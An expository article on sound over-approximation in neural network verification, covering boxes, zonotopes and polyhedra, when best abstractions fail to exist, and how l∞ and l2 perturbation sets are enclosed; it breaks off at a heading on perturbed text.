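# Sound over-approximation in neural network verification when no best abstraction exists

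## What does a verifier compute, and what would a best abstraction give it?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, which is usually infinite. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs automatically. Verifiers that can handle large networks mostly replace the exact set of values that can occur inside the network with a simpler set that contains it, and picking that simpler set is much of the difficulty.

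### The network and the claim about it

A feedforward network is a composition of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function σ. Given an input x, the layer returns σ(Ax + b). A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer applies it separately to each number, or neuron.

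Even tiny networks can be hard to interpret. One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three ReLU neurons, and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which is the larger of x₁ and x₂. A network with the same architecture but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 maps (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79. It seems to approximate the maximum, but we can't tell from three samples how large the error gets on other inputs.

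A network that classifies images has one output per class, and its prediction is the class with the largest output. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Take an image c that shows a 7. A typical demand, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses as an example, is that the prediction stay the same for every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1. Those images form the perturbation set

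X = {x : |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ 0.1 for every pixel i}.

The outputs in which the score for "7" exceeds the other nine scores form a second set, C. Together X and C make up a specification, which is true exactly when f(X) ⊆ C, where f(X) is the set of all outputs that the network f produces on X. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) uses this general form, which also covers claims unrelated to images. For a network that steers aircraft away from each other, X might contain all situations in which the intruding aircraft is distant and slow, and C all outputs that raise no alarm.

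Running the network on every member of X is infeasible, even though a computer can represent only finitely many images. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues considered a smaller perturbation set, in which only 84 pixels of one digit may become brighter, and counted more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images in it at 64-bit precision.

### Why verifiers do not compute f(X) exactly

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or returns 0. Once we fix which neurons do which, the network is a linear function on the inputs that fit that pattern, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

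No known method avoids this blow-up in general. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, prove that for ReLU networks it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given set, where linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the outputs. The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" when given the pattern of active and inactive neurons. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode a logical formula, so that deciding whether the network can signal "true" amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution. For instance, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) acts as an "or" on three inputs with values 0 or 1, because it equals 1 if at least one of them is 1 and equals 0 if none is.

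Katz and colleagues had announced the result in 2017, but their proof did not bound the size of the input to be guessed, and it allowed real numbers between 0 and 1 that correspond to no assignment of truth values. Sälzer and Lange fixed both gaps and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

A proof of robustness must show the opposite, that *no* image in X gets a wrong label. For the 7, this means nine reachability questions, one for each other digit, and the answer to each must be "no". Proving robustness is therefore the complement of an NP-complete problem, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it either. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), verification is as hard for even extremely narrow ReLU networks as in the general case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network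 Verification* (2025) concludes from further hardness results that reasonable running times require heuristics or specially built networks.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if it proves every true specification, given enough time. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers resort to splitting the problem into cases, exponentially many at worst, while incomplete verifiers solve an approximate problem in polynomial time but leave some true specifications unproved.

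The approximate problem is to find an over-approximation, or enclosure, of f(X), meaning a set that contains every output the network can reach and possibly others. If the enclosure lies inside C, then so does f(X), and the verifier returns "proved". If part of the enclosure lies outside C, the network may never produce the points in that part, so the verifier returns "unknown". In Albarghouthi's two-class example, if the first score lies in [0.1, 0.2] and the second in [0.3, 0.4], the second class always wins. If the second interval is [0.15, 0.4] instead, the two overlap, and the intervals alone don't establish which class wins. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a tool with a third result, "falsified", which it returns when it has established a violation.

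### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

The theory behind such enclosures is abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs and Gehr and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2018. It starts from an abstract domain, the family of simple sets that a verifier can represent. The computer stores each set as a description a, a short list of numbers. The concretisation γ maps a to the set of points γ(a) that it describes. Each layer f also needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes the description of a set enclosing the layer's inputs and returns the description of a set enclosing its outputs.

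The simplest common domain consists of boxes. A box gives each variable its own interval:

{x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i}.

It records nothing about how the variables move together. A zonotope does record some of this. It is a centrally symmetric polytope, written as a centre c plus fixed vectors gⱼ, each multiplied by a noise term εⱼ:

{c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ : every εⱼ in [−1, 1]}.

Two variables that share a noise term rise and fall together. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the two scores of a classifier are 2 + ε₁ and 4 + ε₁ + ε₂. Taken separately, they range over [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap. Their difference is 2 + ε₂, which is at least 1, so the second score is always larger.

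A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities:

{x : Ax ≤ b}.

Every box is a zonotope and every zonotope is a polyhedron, so each step up allows tighter enclosures but requires more computation. The verifier can read a variable's bounds directly from a box. For a zonotope it has to compute one sum of absolute values per variable, and for a polyhedron it has to solve a linear program to bound a single variable.

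Gehr and colleagues compare the three on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Suppose the next layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, whose smallest value on these points is −1.

| Domain | Enclosure of the four points | Whole-number points inside | Lower bound on 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 | 9 | −3 |
| Zonotope | x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | 7 | −2 |
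| Polyhedron | x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ | 5 | −1 |

The zonotope and the polyhedron both prove that 2x₁ − x₂ never falls below −2, but the box does not. The stronger claim that 2x₁ − x₂ never falls below −1 is also true, but of these three enclosures only the polyhedron proves it.

### Why the final enclosure is sound

Two conditions guarantee that the last enclosure misses no output. The first concerns the input: the description a₀ with which the verifier starts must cover the perturbation set, so that X ⊆ γ(a₀). For the image of the 7 this is easy, since X is itself a box, with the interval [cᵢ − 0.1, cᵢ + 0.1] for pixel i. The second concerns each layer f and its transformer f#. For every description a in the domain,

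f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

In words: run the layer on any point of the old enclosure, and the result lies in the new one.

Let the network consist of layers f₁, …, fₘ. Write X₀ for X and Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁) for the exact set of values after layer i, and let the verifier compute aᵢ = fᵢ#(aᵢ₋₁). Then Xᵢ ⊆ γ(aᵢ) at every layer, by induction. For i = 0 this is the first condition. If it holds for i − 1, then Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁) ⊆ fᵢ(γ(aᵢ₋₁)), because applying a function to a larger set cannot lose any results. By the second condition, fᵢ(γ(aᵢ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(fᵢ#(aᵢ₋₁)) = γ(aᵢ). At the last layer this gives f(X) ⊆ γ(aₘ), so if the verifier finds that γ(aₘ) ⊆ C, the specification is true. The argument assumes exact real arithmetic, and rounding errors in software can break either condition.

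The proof uses only γ and set inclusion. It doesn't depend on how a₀ or f# was chosen, whether a tighter enclosure was available, or whether the domain contains a tightest one. The classical theory assumes more structure: a second map, α, which sends each set of points to its smallest description, and a domain that forms a complete lattice, meaning that every collection of descriptions has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Lemesle and colleagues point out that the method works without a complete lattice, as with convex polyhedra, and without any lattice at all, as with zonotopes, provided that each operation has a sound abstraction. Singh and colleagues likewise require of α only that its result contain the set it describes. Because the proof doesn't require a particular transformer, a verifier may run two different sound transformers on the same layer and keep the intersection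 of their results, which is also sound.

### One small network, two enclosures

Soundness doesn't limit how loose an enclosure may be, and a very small network shows how much the domain matters. The network copies an input x in [0, 1] into two neurons, applies ReLU to both and subtracts one result from the other. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 for every x.

With boxes, each copy has the interval [0, 1], and ReLU changes neither. The boxes allow one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1, so subtracting them gives the output interval [−1, 1]. With zonotopes, x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, and both copies share the same ε. ReLU again changes nothing because x is never negative, and the subtraction gives the exact output, (0.5 + 0.5ε) − (0.5 + 0.5ε) = 0. Albarghouthi works through a similar network, which adds x to −x, and gets the same two results.

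The zonotope result was exact partly because of the input range. Suppose x runs over [−1, 1], so that x = ε. ReLU now bends inside the range, and no zonotope can represent it exactly. A transformer from the same textbook encloses ReLU(x) by 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25ε′, where ε′ is a fresh noise term that absorbs the error. If the verifier treats the two neurons one at a time, each gets its own fresh term. The subtraction cancels the shared terms but not the fresh ones, so the output interval is [−0.5, 0.5]. This is half as wide as the box result, which is still [−1, 1], but it is no longer exact, and its width depends on which ReLU enclosure the transformer's designer chose.

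### What a best abstraction would settle

With boxes, that last dependence need not arise. The smallest and largest values of each coordinate over a bounded set S of points define a box that contains S and lies inside every other box containing S. This box is the best abstraction of S, meaning a sound enclosure in the domain that lies inside every other sound enclosure there. In symbols, b is a best abstraction of S if S ⊆ γ(b), and γ(b) ⊆ γ(a) for every a with S ⊆ γ(a). A set cannot have two different best abstractions, because each would have to lie inside the other.

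When best abstractions always exist, each layer f has a transformer that maps a description a to the best abstraction of f(γ(a)). Singh and colleagues call this the best abstract transformer, since its result lies inside that of every other sound transformer for the same layer. For boxes it is also easy to compute. ReLU sends [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and each bound of a weighted sum uses the lower or upper end of each input interval, depending on the sign of the weight. Two independent implementations of these transformers, with the same layers and exact arithmetic, must therefore produce the same intervals. If the proof fails with those intervals, no other box rule for a single layer can fix it, so the verifier must use a richer domain, split the problem into cases or apply a rule that handles several layers at once.

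A best abstraction is only as precise as its domain allows. Every box step in the subtraction network was the best possible, yet the output interval was [−1, 1] rather than the single point 0, which is the best box for the network as a whole. The analysis lost precision at the first step, where the points (x, x) form a diagonal line and the smallest box around that line is a full square. Singh and colleagues note that, in general, composing two best transformers need not give the best transformer for the composition.

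Boxes therefore have a best answer, the smallest enclosing box, but it is often too loose to prove anything, so verifiers turn to richer domains. Singh and colleagues write that in these domains a smallest enclosure "typically does not exist". Albarghouthi notes that with zonotopes, even a single ReLU has infinitely many candidate shapes, so designing an abstract transformer "becomes an art".

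## When does no best abstraction exist, and what can be done instead?

Abstract transformers for boxes can be derived by calculation because boxes form a Galois connection with the sets of points they enclose. Zonotopes and polyhedra do not, so although an analysis that uses them can still be sound, its designer has to choose among enclosures when none is the smallest.

### Galois connections and best transformers

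Write a ⊑ b when γ(a) ⊆ γ(b), so that a describes a smaller set than b or the same one. Let α be a map that assigns a description to every set of points. It forms a Galois connection with γ if, for every set S and every description a,

α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

The right-hand side means that a is a sound enclosure of S. If a = α(S), the left-hand side is true, so α(S) is a sound enclosure. If a is any other sound enclosure, the equivalence gives α(S) ⊑ a, so α(S) is the best abstraction of S. Conversely, if every set has a best abstraction, the map from each set to its best abstraction forms a Galois connection with γ.

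Boxes have such a map, since every nonempty bounded set has a smallest enclosing box. Cousot (1999), in *Abstraction in Abstract Interpretation*, adds an empty interval and allows infinite endpoints, so empty and unbounded sets also have a best abstraction.

Given a Galois connection, the best transformer for a layer f is α∘f∘γ. It applies f to every point that an abstract element a describes and encloses the results as tightly as the domain allows. It is sound because α(S) always encloses S. It is the best because any sound transformer f# satisfies f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)), which by the Galois connection is equivalent to α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f#(a).

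The formula lets a designer derive a transformer instead of guessing one. Suppose a network multiplies a number in [−1, 2] by a number in [3, 4]. Here γ gives every pair of such numbers, which form a rectangle. The product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so its extremes lie at the corners, where it equals −3, −4, 6 and 8. Then α returns the interval from the smallest to the largest, [−4, 8]. Lemesle and colleagues give the general rule that the bounds are the minimum and maximum of the four products of end points.

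The derivation is not always this easy. Zheng and Yao (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Analyzers* that α∘f∘γ is a definition and doesn't necessarily come with an algorithm. In their experiments, which use ordinary programs, they express the operation as a logical formula and use a solver to find the largest value of each quantity that the domain bounds.

A set S has a best abstraction exactly when the intersection of all its enclosures is in the domain. A best abstraction lies inside every other enclosure, so it equals this intersection. Conversely, if the intersection is in the domain, it is an enclosure of S that lies inside all the others. Every set has a best abstraction in the box domain, since any intersection of boxes is a box, possibly an empty one. Cousot gives the general result that a domain with a Galois connection is closed under arbitrary intersections.

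*Abstract Interpretation Frameworks* (Cousot and Cousot, 1992) describes two ways a domain can lack a best abstraction for a set that has at least one enclosure. The set's enclosures may keep shrinking without ever reaching a smallest one. They may also form separate shrinking sequences, even finite ones, where the enclosures in one sequence cannot be ranked against those in another.

### A disc has no best polygon

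Cousot and Cousot's example of endless shrinking is a sphere enclosed by convex polyhedra. The same argument works in the plane. Let D be the unit disc, and let P be any convex polygon that contains it. P has finitely many straight sides, so it can't equal D and must contain a point p outside D, at a distance |p| > 1 from the centre.

The tangent to the disc D at u = p/|p| bounds the half-plane {x : u·x ≤ 1}. This half-plane contains all of D, because u·x ≤ |x| ≤ 1 for every x in D. It doesn't contain p, because u·p = |p| > 1. Cutting P along the tangent therefore gives a strictly smaller convex polygon that still contains D. Since this works for every P, no polygon is the smallest.

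Regular polygons whose sides touch the disc show how the improvement shrinks as sides are added. A polygon with n sides has area n·tan(π/n), which is 3.314 for 8 sides and 3.183 for 16, against π ≈ 3.142 for the disc. Going from 8 sides to 16 removes about three quarters of the excess area, and going to 32 would remove about three quarters of what is left. A verifier can therefore get arbitrarily close to the disc, but it has to stop at some number of sides, and there is no natural choice. Each extra side adds another inequality to store and carry through later layers.

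The polyhedra domain lacks a best abstraction for some sets only because an intersection of infinitely many polyhedra may not be a polyhedron. The intersection of two polyhedra is a polyhedron, so a verifier that has two incomparable polyhedra around the same set can intersect them to get a tighter one.

### A triangle has no best zonotope

Two enclosures are enough to show that a set can lack a best zonotope abstraction. Let T be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The unit square contains T and is a zonotope, with x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The parallelogram given by 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x + y ≤ 1 also contains T and is a zonotope, with x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 0.5ε₂ − 0.5ε₁.

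Any point in both shapes satisfies x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1, so their intersection is exactly T. A best zonotope would have to contain T and lie inside both shapes, so it would have to be T itself. But every zonotope is centrally symmetric and no triangle is, so T has no best zonotope.

Neither the unit square nor the parallelogram contains the other, and both are minimal, meaning that no smaller zonotope inside them contains T. Suppose a zonotope with centre c contains T and fits inside the square. It contains points with x = 0 and x = 1, so by symmetry it also contains points with x = 2c₁ and x = 2c₁ − 1. Both values must lie in [0, 1], so c₁ = 0.5, and likewise c₂ = 0.5. The zonotope then contains (1, 1), the mirror image of (0, 0) through c, so it contains all four corners and is the whole square. The same argument, with x + y in place of y, shows that the parallelogram is minimal.

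Area does not settle which zonotope is best. The four zonotopes in the table all contain the triangle T and have area exactly 1, twice that of T. The hexagon's corners are those of T and their reflections through the point (1/3, 1/3).

| Shape | Range of x | Range of y | Range of x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle T itself | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Unit square | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
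| Parallelogram with fourth corner (1, −1) | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Parallelogram with fourth corner (−1, 1) | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Hexagon | [−1/3, 1] | [−1/3, 1] | [0, 4/3] |

Each parallelogram, including the square, gives two of the three ranges exactly and overshoots the third by 1. The hexagon overshoots all three by 1/3. The square is exact if the next layer uses only x and y separately, but it is the worst of the four if the next layer computes x + y.

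A single ReLU can produce such a triangle. The points (z, ReLU(z)) for z in [−1, 1] form a bent line, and the smallest convex set containing them is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). An invertible affine map takes T to this triangle and zonotopes to zonotopes, so even one unstable neuron (one whose input can be positive or negative) has no best zonotope.

A bounded set has a best abstraction in the polyhedra or zonotope domain exactly when its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set containing it, belongs to that domain. The hull is the intersection of all half-spaces that contain the set. Half-spaces are polyhedra, so a best polyhedron must lie inside all of them and therefore equal the hull. For zonotopes, each half-space can be replaced by a large tilted box that lies inside it, has one face on its boundary and still contains the set. These boxes are zonotopes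 and their intersection is also the hull, so a best zonotope must equal the hull too.

### When the best polyhedron exists but costs too much

By the same rule, ReLU networks do have best polyhedra. If the input to a layer of n ReLU neurons is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron), then the inputs that produce a given pattern of active and inactive neurons also form a polytope. The layer is linear on those inputs, so their outputs form a polytope too. The complete image is the union of at most 2ⁿ such output polytopes, and its convex hull is the hull of their finitely many corners. This hull is therefore a polyhedron, and it is the best one. The same argument applies to a whole ReLU network, using the combined activation patterns of all its layers.

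This computation can take exponential time because the number of patterns can grow exponentially, and so can the number of corners. For example, a box in n dimensions needs only 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ corners. We also can't expect a shortcut for whole networks. The outputs that give the image of a 7 its correct label form a convex set, so this set contains all the network's outputs exactly when it contains the convex hull of those outputs. An algorithm that computed the hull's inequalities in polynomial time would therefore also decide robustness in polynomial time, and no such algorithm is known.

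With the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), there may be no best polyhedron. Suppose two sigmoid neurons receive t and 2t, where t ranges over [0, 1]. Their outputs trace a curve from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.731, 0.881) that always bends in the same direction. The curve is part of the boundary of its convex hull, so the hull isn't a polygon, and adding tangents always gives a tighter enclosure, as with the disc. But if the two inputs range independently over intervals, each output fills its own interval, so the image is a box, which is itself the best polyhedron.

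If a best polyhedron exists, more computing time or a better algorithm can bring a verifier's result closer to it, and researchers can measure the remaining gap. If none exists, more time still yields a smaller enclosure, but the verifier can never reach a smallest one.

### Best steps and the best result

The subtraction network showed that the best box at every step need not give the best box for the whole network. The formula for best transformers explains why. For two layers f and g, the best transformer of the composition is α∘g∘f∘γ. Composing the two best transformers gives

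(α∘g∘γ)∘(α∘f∘γ) = α∘g∘(γ∘α)∘f∘γ.

The difference is the γ∘α in the middle, which replaces the exact intermediate values with their enclosure. This adds points unless the domain can represent the values exactly, and g may map the added points to extra outputs. In the subtraction network, γ∘α turned a diagonal line into a full square.

Albarghouthi describes the standard remedy of combining several operations and designing one transformer for the combination. Zheng and Yao note that their solver-based method can treat a whole loop-free piece of a program as one operation, which reduces the precision lost by composing separate transformers.

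Best transformers do give a weaker guarantee, however. An analysis that uses them at every layer is at least as precise as one that uses any other sound transformers in the same domain. After the first layer, the enclosure from the best transformer lies inside the other one. Because α and γ both preserve inclusion, a best transformer never returns a larger enclosure for a smaller input, so the ordering persists through every later layer. With boxes, taking the tightest box at each layer therefore gives the tightest final box that any layer-by-layer box analysis can produce.

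Zonotopes don't provide this guarantee. The unit square is a minimal zonotope enclosing T, but if the next layer computes x + y, a verifier that chose it will get a looser bound than another enclosure would have given. Whether an enclosure is a good choice at one layer depends on what the later layers compute.

### Changing the domain

Cousot and Cousot list several responses when no best abstraction exists. They include changing the domain so that it has one, by removing or adding sets.

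Removing sets can make the remaining ones easy to rank. Their example is to replace polyhedra with boxes, which gives every set a best enclosure but makes the results much less precise. A milder restriction keeps slanted sides but fixes their directions. Zheng and Yao test one such domain, octagons, whose constraints have the form ±x ± y ≤ c or bound a single variable. For each direction, the best c is the largest value of the left-hand side on the set. For the unit disc this gives |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 and |x + y|, |x − y| ≤ √2, which is the regular octagon of area 3.314. This is the best octagon of this kind, though not the best polygon, so the question of where to stop has an answer. The triangle T itself belongs to the domain, because x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1 are all allowed constraints.

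A designer may have to give up only a little to restore a best abstraction, as an example from logic programming shows. An analysis shortens long expressions by replacing deeply nested parts with variables. If the same part appears twice, the analysis can use one variable for both, which records that they are equal, or use separate variables and keep more of the structure of one of them. Neither result is more precise than the other. Cousot and Cousot report that Marriott and Søndergaard restored a best abstraction by forbidding repeated variables, so that the analysis never records such equalities.

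The opposite response is to add sets to the domain. In a conjunctive completion, each description is a collection of old descriptions and represents their intersection. Cousot and Cousot mention a variable whose value is always positive and even. A domain that can express each fact but not both together has two incomparable descriptions of the variable, and the completed domain keeps both. Likewise, the unit square and the parallelogram together describe T exactly.

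In a disjunctive completion, a collection represents the union of its members. This also captures T, which is the union of three parallelograms. The corners of each parallelogram are one corner of T, the midpoints of the two sides that meet there, and the midpoint of the opposite side. Unions suit ReLU layers in particular because each activation pattern contributes one piece.

Both completions can cause a combinatorial explosion, since the analysis has to carry many descriptions through every step. Neither solves the problem of the disc. An exact conjunction would need infinitely many polygons, and any finite union of polygons that covers the disc also includes points outside it, some of which another tangent could cut off. Cousot and Cousot also consider admitting all convex sets, which would include the disc, but a computer cannot finitely represent an arbitrary convex set. Adding sets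 therefore helps most when a small number of the old sets can describe the exact set.

### Choosing an enclosure

The remaining option is to keep the domain, do without a best abstraction, and choose arbitrarily among the sound enclosures, preferably among the minimal ones if there are any. Cousot and Cousot distinguish two times at which this choice can be made.

A designer can fix the choice in advance by building it into the transformer, which then always gives the same output for the same input, regardless of the rest of the analysis. Lemesle and colleagues use such a rule as a last resort for zonotopes. They know of no general algorithm that encloses an arbitrary set directly in a zonotope, but one can always enclose the set in a box and then write the box as a zonotope. For the triangle T, this rule gives the unit square. For the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and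 (1, −1), it gives a rectangle of twice the area, although the parallelogram is already a zonotope and needs no enclosure. Fixed rules are predictable and take little computation, but they can give poor results in cases their designer didn't anticipate.

Alternatively, the analysis can choose while it runs. In the 1992 paper, the choice at each step may depend on the results of earlier steps. Cousot's example from 1999 shows that considering the next step can also help. In it, a domain of signs can record "at most 0" and "at least 0" but has no entry for exactly 0, so the set {0} has two enclosures, and neither contains the other. If the program next adds −1, "at most 0" is the better choice, because the sum of two numbers that are at most 0 is also at most 0. With "at least 0", the analysis would have to allow for every sign. If the program adds 1 instead, "at least 0" is better, by the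 same reasoning with the signs reversed.

No rule based only on the set {0} can get both cases right. The problem is easy to avoid in this small example, and Cousot remarks that the classical rule of signs has no entry for 0 because people simplify x + 0 to x beforehand. The zonotopes around T show the same dependence but have no such easy fix. In a neural network, unlike in many programs, the later layers and their weights are known before the analysis starts, so a verifier can take them into account when it chooses an abstraction.

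Verifiers also have to choose among abstractions when they simplify a zonotope for speed. The number of noise terms grows as the analysis proceeds, and Albarghouthi notes that verifiers occasionally use heuristics to eliminate some of them. The simplified zonotope must still contain every point in the original for the analysis to stay sound, and there are again many ways to do this.

### What soundness requires, and what is lost

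The earlier soundness proof still holds because it doesn't need a best abstraction. The formula α∘f∘γ also gives a sound transformer even if α returns an enclosure that isn't the best, but the transformer is then no longer guaranteed to be the best one. Cousot and Cousot use the formula with an α that selects a minimal enclosure but not a best one.

Work on neural networks relies on this weaker requirement, though not always explicitly. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) requires only that a domain have a sound abstraction function and a sound transformer for each operation. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) first defines a Galois connection and then lists boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra as classical domains, although only boxes have such a connection. Its soundness condition for transformers uses only γ, so soundness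 doesn't depend on the connection. Lemesle and colleagues also attribute the soundness of their method to a Galois connection, although they apply the method to zonotopes as well. The method is sound, but for zonotopes its soundness has to be justified by the earlier proof.

When no best abstraction exists, a designer first loses guidance. Cousot (1996), in *Abstract Interpretation*, contrasts two ways of working. In one, the designer picks a domain and transformers by intuition and then proves them sound, but the choice of domain doesn't suggest what the transformers should be. In the other, the designer starts from the exact behaviour and α and derives the transformers by algebra, which makes them sound by construction. Without a best abstraction, the designer can still derive transformers from a chosen α, but the theory no longer supplies that α, and a different choice leads by equally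 valid steps to a different verifier.

Without a best abstraction, smaller problems may also become harder. Under a Galois connection, α preserves inclusion: if S ⊆ S′, then α(S) ⊑ α(S′). Cousot and Cousot show that an α which only selects minimal enclosures need not preserve it. Let α send T to the unit square, and let P be the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). P is a zonotope, so its only minimal enclosure is P itself. Suppose the verifier must prove that x + y never exceeds 1. It succeeds for P, where the bound is exact, but fails for the smaller set T, because the square contains the point (1, 1). A user who shrinks a perturbation set to make a proof easier may therefore cause a previously successful proof to fail.

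Without a best abstraction, a domain is also harder to judge separately from the software that uses it. Zheng and Yao measure domains by counting the impossible values that the best abstraction includes. For positive whole numbers x and y with xy ≤ 6, there are 14 possible pairs, while the best box contains 36, so 22 of its pairs are spurious. On 2,006 formulas from two program analysers, they report an average precision of 76.1% for boxes and 77.2% for octagons, with median analysis times of 0.48 and 4.65 seconds. The formulas describe fixed-width integers in ordinary programs, so these figures don't apply to neural networks. The method also depends on best abstractions, so Zheng and Yao restrict it to domains that have them. A comparable score for zonotopes would measure the domain together with some rule for choosing among its enclosures, and a better rule could change the score.

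## How is the set of perturbed inputs enclosed?

The soundness proof starts from a description a₀ that covers the perturbation set. The verifier can represent some perturbation sets exactly, but for others, such as all rotations of an image by up to 30 degrees, it has to choose an enclosure before it analyzes the first layer.

### When each pixel varies separately

The most common perturbation set is the l∞ ball. The l∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, so the ball of radius ε around an image c contains every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. This is a box, like the perturbation set for the image of the 7, so the verifier can store it exactly. It remains a box if we also require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, consider another box, in which an attacker may repaint a frame around the edge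 of the image but can't change the rest.

Intervals can represent an l∞ ball of inputs exactly, but the analysis that follows may still be too imprecise to prove robustness. A support vector machine compares the input x with stored training examples x₁, …, x_N. It computes a weighted sum of the similarities k(xᵢ, x), subtracts a constant and returns the sign of the result. One of Ranzato and Zanella's examples has two inputs, four stored examples and k(xᵢ, x) = (xᵢ·x)². The classifier returns +1 on the whole l∞ ball of radius 1 around (5, 1). Interval arithmetic only places the result between −9.23 and 12.74, because each input appears in all four squares and intervals treat these appearances as unrelated. A restricted kind of zonotope gives 0.20 to 3.07, which proves that the sign is positive on the whole ball. This zonotope has one noise term per input and one more that collects the errors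 of all nonlinear operations, so the number of terms stays fixed during the analysis.

Neither method is always tighter. For (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)² with both inputs in [−1, 1], intervals give [−4, 16]. Ranzato and Zanella report [−6, 14] for their zonotopes, but this range is unsound because the expression equals 15 at (1, −1). Their calculation subtracts the error terms of the two squares as if they were the same quantity. The errors are unrelated, so their sizes must be added, as in the first example, which gives [−7, 15]. Even after this correction, neither range contains the other, and the verifier runs both methods and intersects the results.

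The lack of best abstractions causes less trouble for this verifier than in ordinary program analysis. When a program branches, the analysis has to merge the enclosures from both branches, ideally into their least upper bound, which may not exist for zonotopes. Loops may require widening, which enlarges an enclosure so that the analysis terminates. The formula of a support vector machine has neither branches nor loops, so the verifier needs only a sound rule for each arithmetic operation. Ranzato and Zanella note that the same is true for neural networks. A ReLU has two cases, but a verifier can enclose it as a single function.

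### Euclidean balls and the dual norm

The l2 ball of radius ε contains every image at Euclidean distance at most ε from c. It allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many. Like the disc, it has a curved boundary, so it has no best enclosing polyhedron.

The ℓ₂ ball does have a best box, with the interval [cᵢ − ε, cᵢ + ε] for pixel i, but this box can be very loose. Suppose the verifier needs the smallest value of w·x for a weight vector w. On the ball this is w·c − ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. On the box it is w·c − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. The two values are equal if only one weight is nonzero. In the worst case, all n weights have the same size and ‖w‖₁ is √n times ‖w‖₂, a factor of 28 for an image with 784 pixels. For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, the factor is still typically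 about 22. A polyhedron with more sides would be tighter, but the number of sides needed for a fixed precision grows exponentially with the dimension.

Linear bound propagation avoids this choice. The verifier starts with the quantity to be bounded, such as the score for "7" minus the score for "1". It works backwards through the network, replacing each activation function with a linear bound, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the original quantity on the perturbation set. It needs the shape of that set only for the last step, where it can minimise the linear function over the ball itself.

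The formula for the minimum covers all lp balls with p ≥ 1. Write x = c + d with ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality states that |w·d| ≤ ‖d‖ₚ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every w some d in the ball attains equality. Therefore

min {w·x + b : ‖x − c‖ₚ ≤ ε} = w·c + b − ε‖w‖_q.

The q-norm is the dual norm, and l2 is its own dual. The dual of l∞ is l1, so for an l∞ ball the formula gives the same bound as the box.

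The verifier also uses the formula for the pre-activation bounds of hidden neurons. Suppose a first-layer neuron receives x₁ + x₂, and the perturbation set is the l2 ball of radius 1 around (0.9, 0.9). The sum then lies in 1.8 ± √2, or about [0.39, 3.21], so the ReLU leaves its input unchanged and needs no approximation. With the enclosing box, the range is [−0.2, 3.8], so the neuron becomes unstable and the verifier has to approximate the ReLU's bend at zero, even though no allowed input reaches it. Keeping the ball removes this error, but not the errors from neurons that are unstable over the ball itself.

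### Perturbed text

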